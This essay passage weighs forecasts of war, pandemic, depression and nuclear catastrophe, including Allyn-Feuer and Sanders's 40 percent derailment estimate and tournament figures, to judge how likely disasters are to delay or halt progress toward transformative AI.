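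*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) divides each year's battle deaths by those of the year before, for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. The most common result was no change, but in any year a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly. Wars between states showed no such tendency, though the data contained only 18 that lasted more than a year. If a blockade of Taiwan began with a few dozen deaths, the final toll could therefore be almost any size.

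Battle deaths are a poor measure of danger to computing. The Second World War killed more soldiers than any other war in the data, yet it led to the electronic computer. The failed invasion of Taiwan that Greitens and colleagues imagined would kill perhaps 150,000 soldiers, less than a hundredth as many, but could destroy most of the world's leading-edge chipmaking.

### A 40 percent chance of derailment

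Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for a drug company, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, directly estimated how likely disasters are to delay AI. Their essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Three of the conditions are that war, pandemics and economic depressions do not delay this kind of AI past 2043, and they gave these probabilities of 70, 90 and 95 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 60 percent chance of avoiding all three delays, which leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one.

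For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began with other people's forecasts. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had given a 14 percent chance of a deadly conflict over Taiwan within five years, which comes to 36 percent over 15 years at a constant rate. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a great-power war by 2043 at 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower numbers, about 30 percent for Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war, but then went up to 40 percent for any severe war because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely. They gave such a war a 75 percent chance of causing the delay, so they put the overall chance that war would cause it at 30 percent.

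Their figure for pandemics relies partly on a study that put the risk of one like the 1918 influenza at about 1 percent a year, or 18 percent over 20 years. Many such pandemics would do too little damage or come too late to matter, so they allowed 5 percent for a natural pandemic that causes the delay and another 5 percent for an engineered one. For depressions, they noted that American patent applications fell by more than 40 percent in the 1930s and did not recover until the 1960s. If a depression like that happens once in 200 years, the chance of one over 20 years is 10 percent, and they assumed that half of such depressions would delay AI past the deadline. Field's figures are a reason to lower that estimate, since the number of scientists in American industrial research rose through the same depression.

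Critics of the essay said that multiplying so many steps forces the answer down. One compared it to saying that the sum of five random quantities has only a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, because each of the five has to be above average. But a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Sanders replied that every probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. He and Allyn-Feuer had raised their estimates of the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics for a world close to powerful AI, and had lowered their estimate of the risk of natural pandemics.

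That answers part of the objection. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the risk of war only after assuming that the world built enormous numbers of new fabs and power stations before 2043. Nobody builds those during a ruinous war, so if they were built, there was probably no such war for most of the period, and 30 percent is then too high. They acknowledge in a footnote that the order of the steps could matter, but they do not work out the effect.

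The three disasters also depend on one another, since a world war might well bring on a depression. This dependence could put the essay's answer of 60 percent off by ten points at most, as long as the separate figures are right. The chance of avoiding all three disasters would be 70 percent if every harmful pandemic and depression coincided with a harmful war, and 55 percent if the three never overlapped.

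A larger problem is that the rest of the forecast now looks too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this kind of AI a 0.4 percent chance of arriving by 2043, largely because they put the chance of its running costs falling below $25 an hour at only 16 percent. They estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and took this as their best guide to what AI would need, with a margin of four powers of ten either way. Even 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 100,000 H100 chips, which would rent for about $170,000 an hour. By 2026 the leading laboratories had AI writing much of their code for a tiny fraction of that. The deadline is still 17 years away and the test includes physical work by robots, but a 0.4 percent chance was much too low.

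The faster progress also affects their estimates for disasters. They assumed that if this kind of AI came by 2043, it would most likely come in the last five years. Nearly 20 years of risk would then precede it, and a delay of only a few years could push it past the deadline. They told readers who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the risk of derailment. Their 40 percent was therefore the chance of a delay past 2043, not of a halt. Most of it came from a war over Taiwan, which would probably slow AI for several years.

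### Forecasts of nuclear war and global catastrophe

Short-term forecasts of nuclear war are common but hard to use. In October 2022, after Russian nuclear threats, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would explode a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, but only a 1.6 percent chance that a nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17 percent. In May 2023, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a Russian nuclear explosion within about 45 days at 5 percent. At that rate, the risk over a full year would be about a third, which few of the traders can have believed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that betting prices for unlikely events are easy to distort, because when someone is determined to bet on a 5 percent event, sensible traders must put up $19 to offset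 each $1 of that person's money.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts argued over the same questions in teams for several months. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 9 percent, and the median expert put it at 20 percent. In 2024 the institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters about a smaller event, a nuclear disaster that kills more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

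The table converts these and some earlier figures into a constant yearly risk, so that forecasts with different deadlines can stand side by side.

| Event | Source | Chance | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hostile nuclear explosion | Metaculus, 2023 | 31% before 2035 | 3% |
| Great-power war | Metaculus, 2022 | 45% by 2043 | 3% |
| A third world war | Metaculus, 2023 | 23% by 2050 | 1% |
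| A war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Clauset | 43% in 100 years | 0.6% |
| Battle deaths above 1% of humanity | Braumoeller | 13% in 100 years | 0.14% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war kills over 10% of humanity | Tournament experts | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
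| Any catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | Tournament experts | 20% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% |

The yearly risks differ by a factor of 60, mostly because they are risks of different things. A single nuclear explosion, for example, could be terrible without affecting computing. In a separate estimate of the risk of nuclear war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined forecasts of different events. They took a 2 percent chance by 2050 of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, which was the median of Sanders's own team in the tournament, and Metaculus figures of 20 to 45 percent for various kinds of world war. They then "split the difference" at 10 percent for a nuclear war between great powers, but a midpoint between forecasts of two other events is not a forecast of that one.

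Only the last four rows come close to describing a halt. The two for any catastrophe need a correction because they include catastrophes caused by AI, to which the experts gave 12 percent and the superforecasters 2 percent. A disaster caused by very advanced AI cannot be the reason nobody built it. Without AI-caused catastrophes, both groups' estimates come to roughly 0.1 percent a year.

Some catastrophes of that size would leave most chipmakers intact, for example a war between India and Pakistan followed by a famine in the poorest countries. If half of all catastrophes of that size ended progress at the frontier for decades, the risk of a halt would be about 0.05 percent a year. Half is a guess. The true share depends on how many fabs a war would hit and how quickly survivors could rebuild, and someone who expects severe nuclear winters might double the estimate. But it is hard to justify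 a risk as high as 1 percent a year from these forecasts, and even that is far below the probability that forecasters on Manifold gave for an invasion of Taiwan.

### How the horizon changes the answer

If the yearly risk is r, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (the rough estimate for a halt) | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
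| 0.5% (close to Clauset's rate for wars as deadly as the Second World War) | 2.5% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 2% (Braumoeller's rate for great-power wars) | 10% | 33% | 78% |

Someone who expects a breakthrough in AI by 2031 can mostly ignore the risk of a halt, but not the risk that a war delays the breakthrough. Both risks matter for a forecast to 2100. Jurvetson's advice to plan on another 20 years of progress is reasonable as far as halts are concerned, since the chance of a halt in that time is around 1 percent.

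The table leaves out uncertainty about the yearly risk, which lowers the long-run figures a little. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 percent a year, the average is 0.5 percent, but the chance of a disaster within 75 years is 28 percent, rather than the 31 percent that a known risk of 0.5 percent would give. At 0.9 percent a year, the disaster has often happened already, so later years add less to the total.

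### What AI forecasters do about catastrophe

Many AI forecasts exclude disasters by definition. Chalmers did so openly with the words "absent defeaters", and Hutter followed him. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told participants to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The respondents' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Newspapers usually reported the date without the condition.

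Allowing for the chance of a halt lowers the forecast only slightly. At 0.5 percent a year, ten times the rough estimate above, the chance of no halt in the 24 years from 2023 to 2047 is 89 percent. The forecast would fall from 50 percent to no less than 44, and probably to about 46, because in many cases the machines would arrive before the disaster. Including wars that only delay AI would lower it further.

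Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the second approach, estimating the risk of disasters separately and reducing the forecast accordingly. Readers can then see the figure and replace it with their own. However, a single discount treats a three-year delay the same as a permanent halt. A forecast with a deadline would be wrong in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the century will look like.

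Kurzweil's curve leaves out disasters, so a reader cannot tell whether he thinks a collapse is unlikely or has not considered it. Date forecasts from markets and contests should include every possible cause of delay. But a trader who correctly bets on the end of industrial civilisation will never collect the winnings, so prices may leave out the worst cases even when traders fear them.

All these methods become less reliable if AI changes the risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how Russia's or China's leaders might see an American company about to produce cheap artificial workers as a threat to their exports and military strength, and might have little time to act. AI could also help someone design a pathogen, though it might help others produce a vaccine sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that they had raised their estimate for war substantially because of AI. Their starting figures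 of 30 and 10 percent for the two wars give a 30 to 40 percent chance of at least one, depending on how much the risks overlap. Their final estimate was 40 percent, so the rise was at most ten points.

The risk of a halt may be greatest in the last few years before a breakthrough in AI. If so, a forecaster who expects AI soon would have fewer years of risk to count, but could not assume that the risk in those years is as low as the past average.
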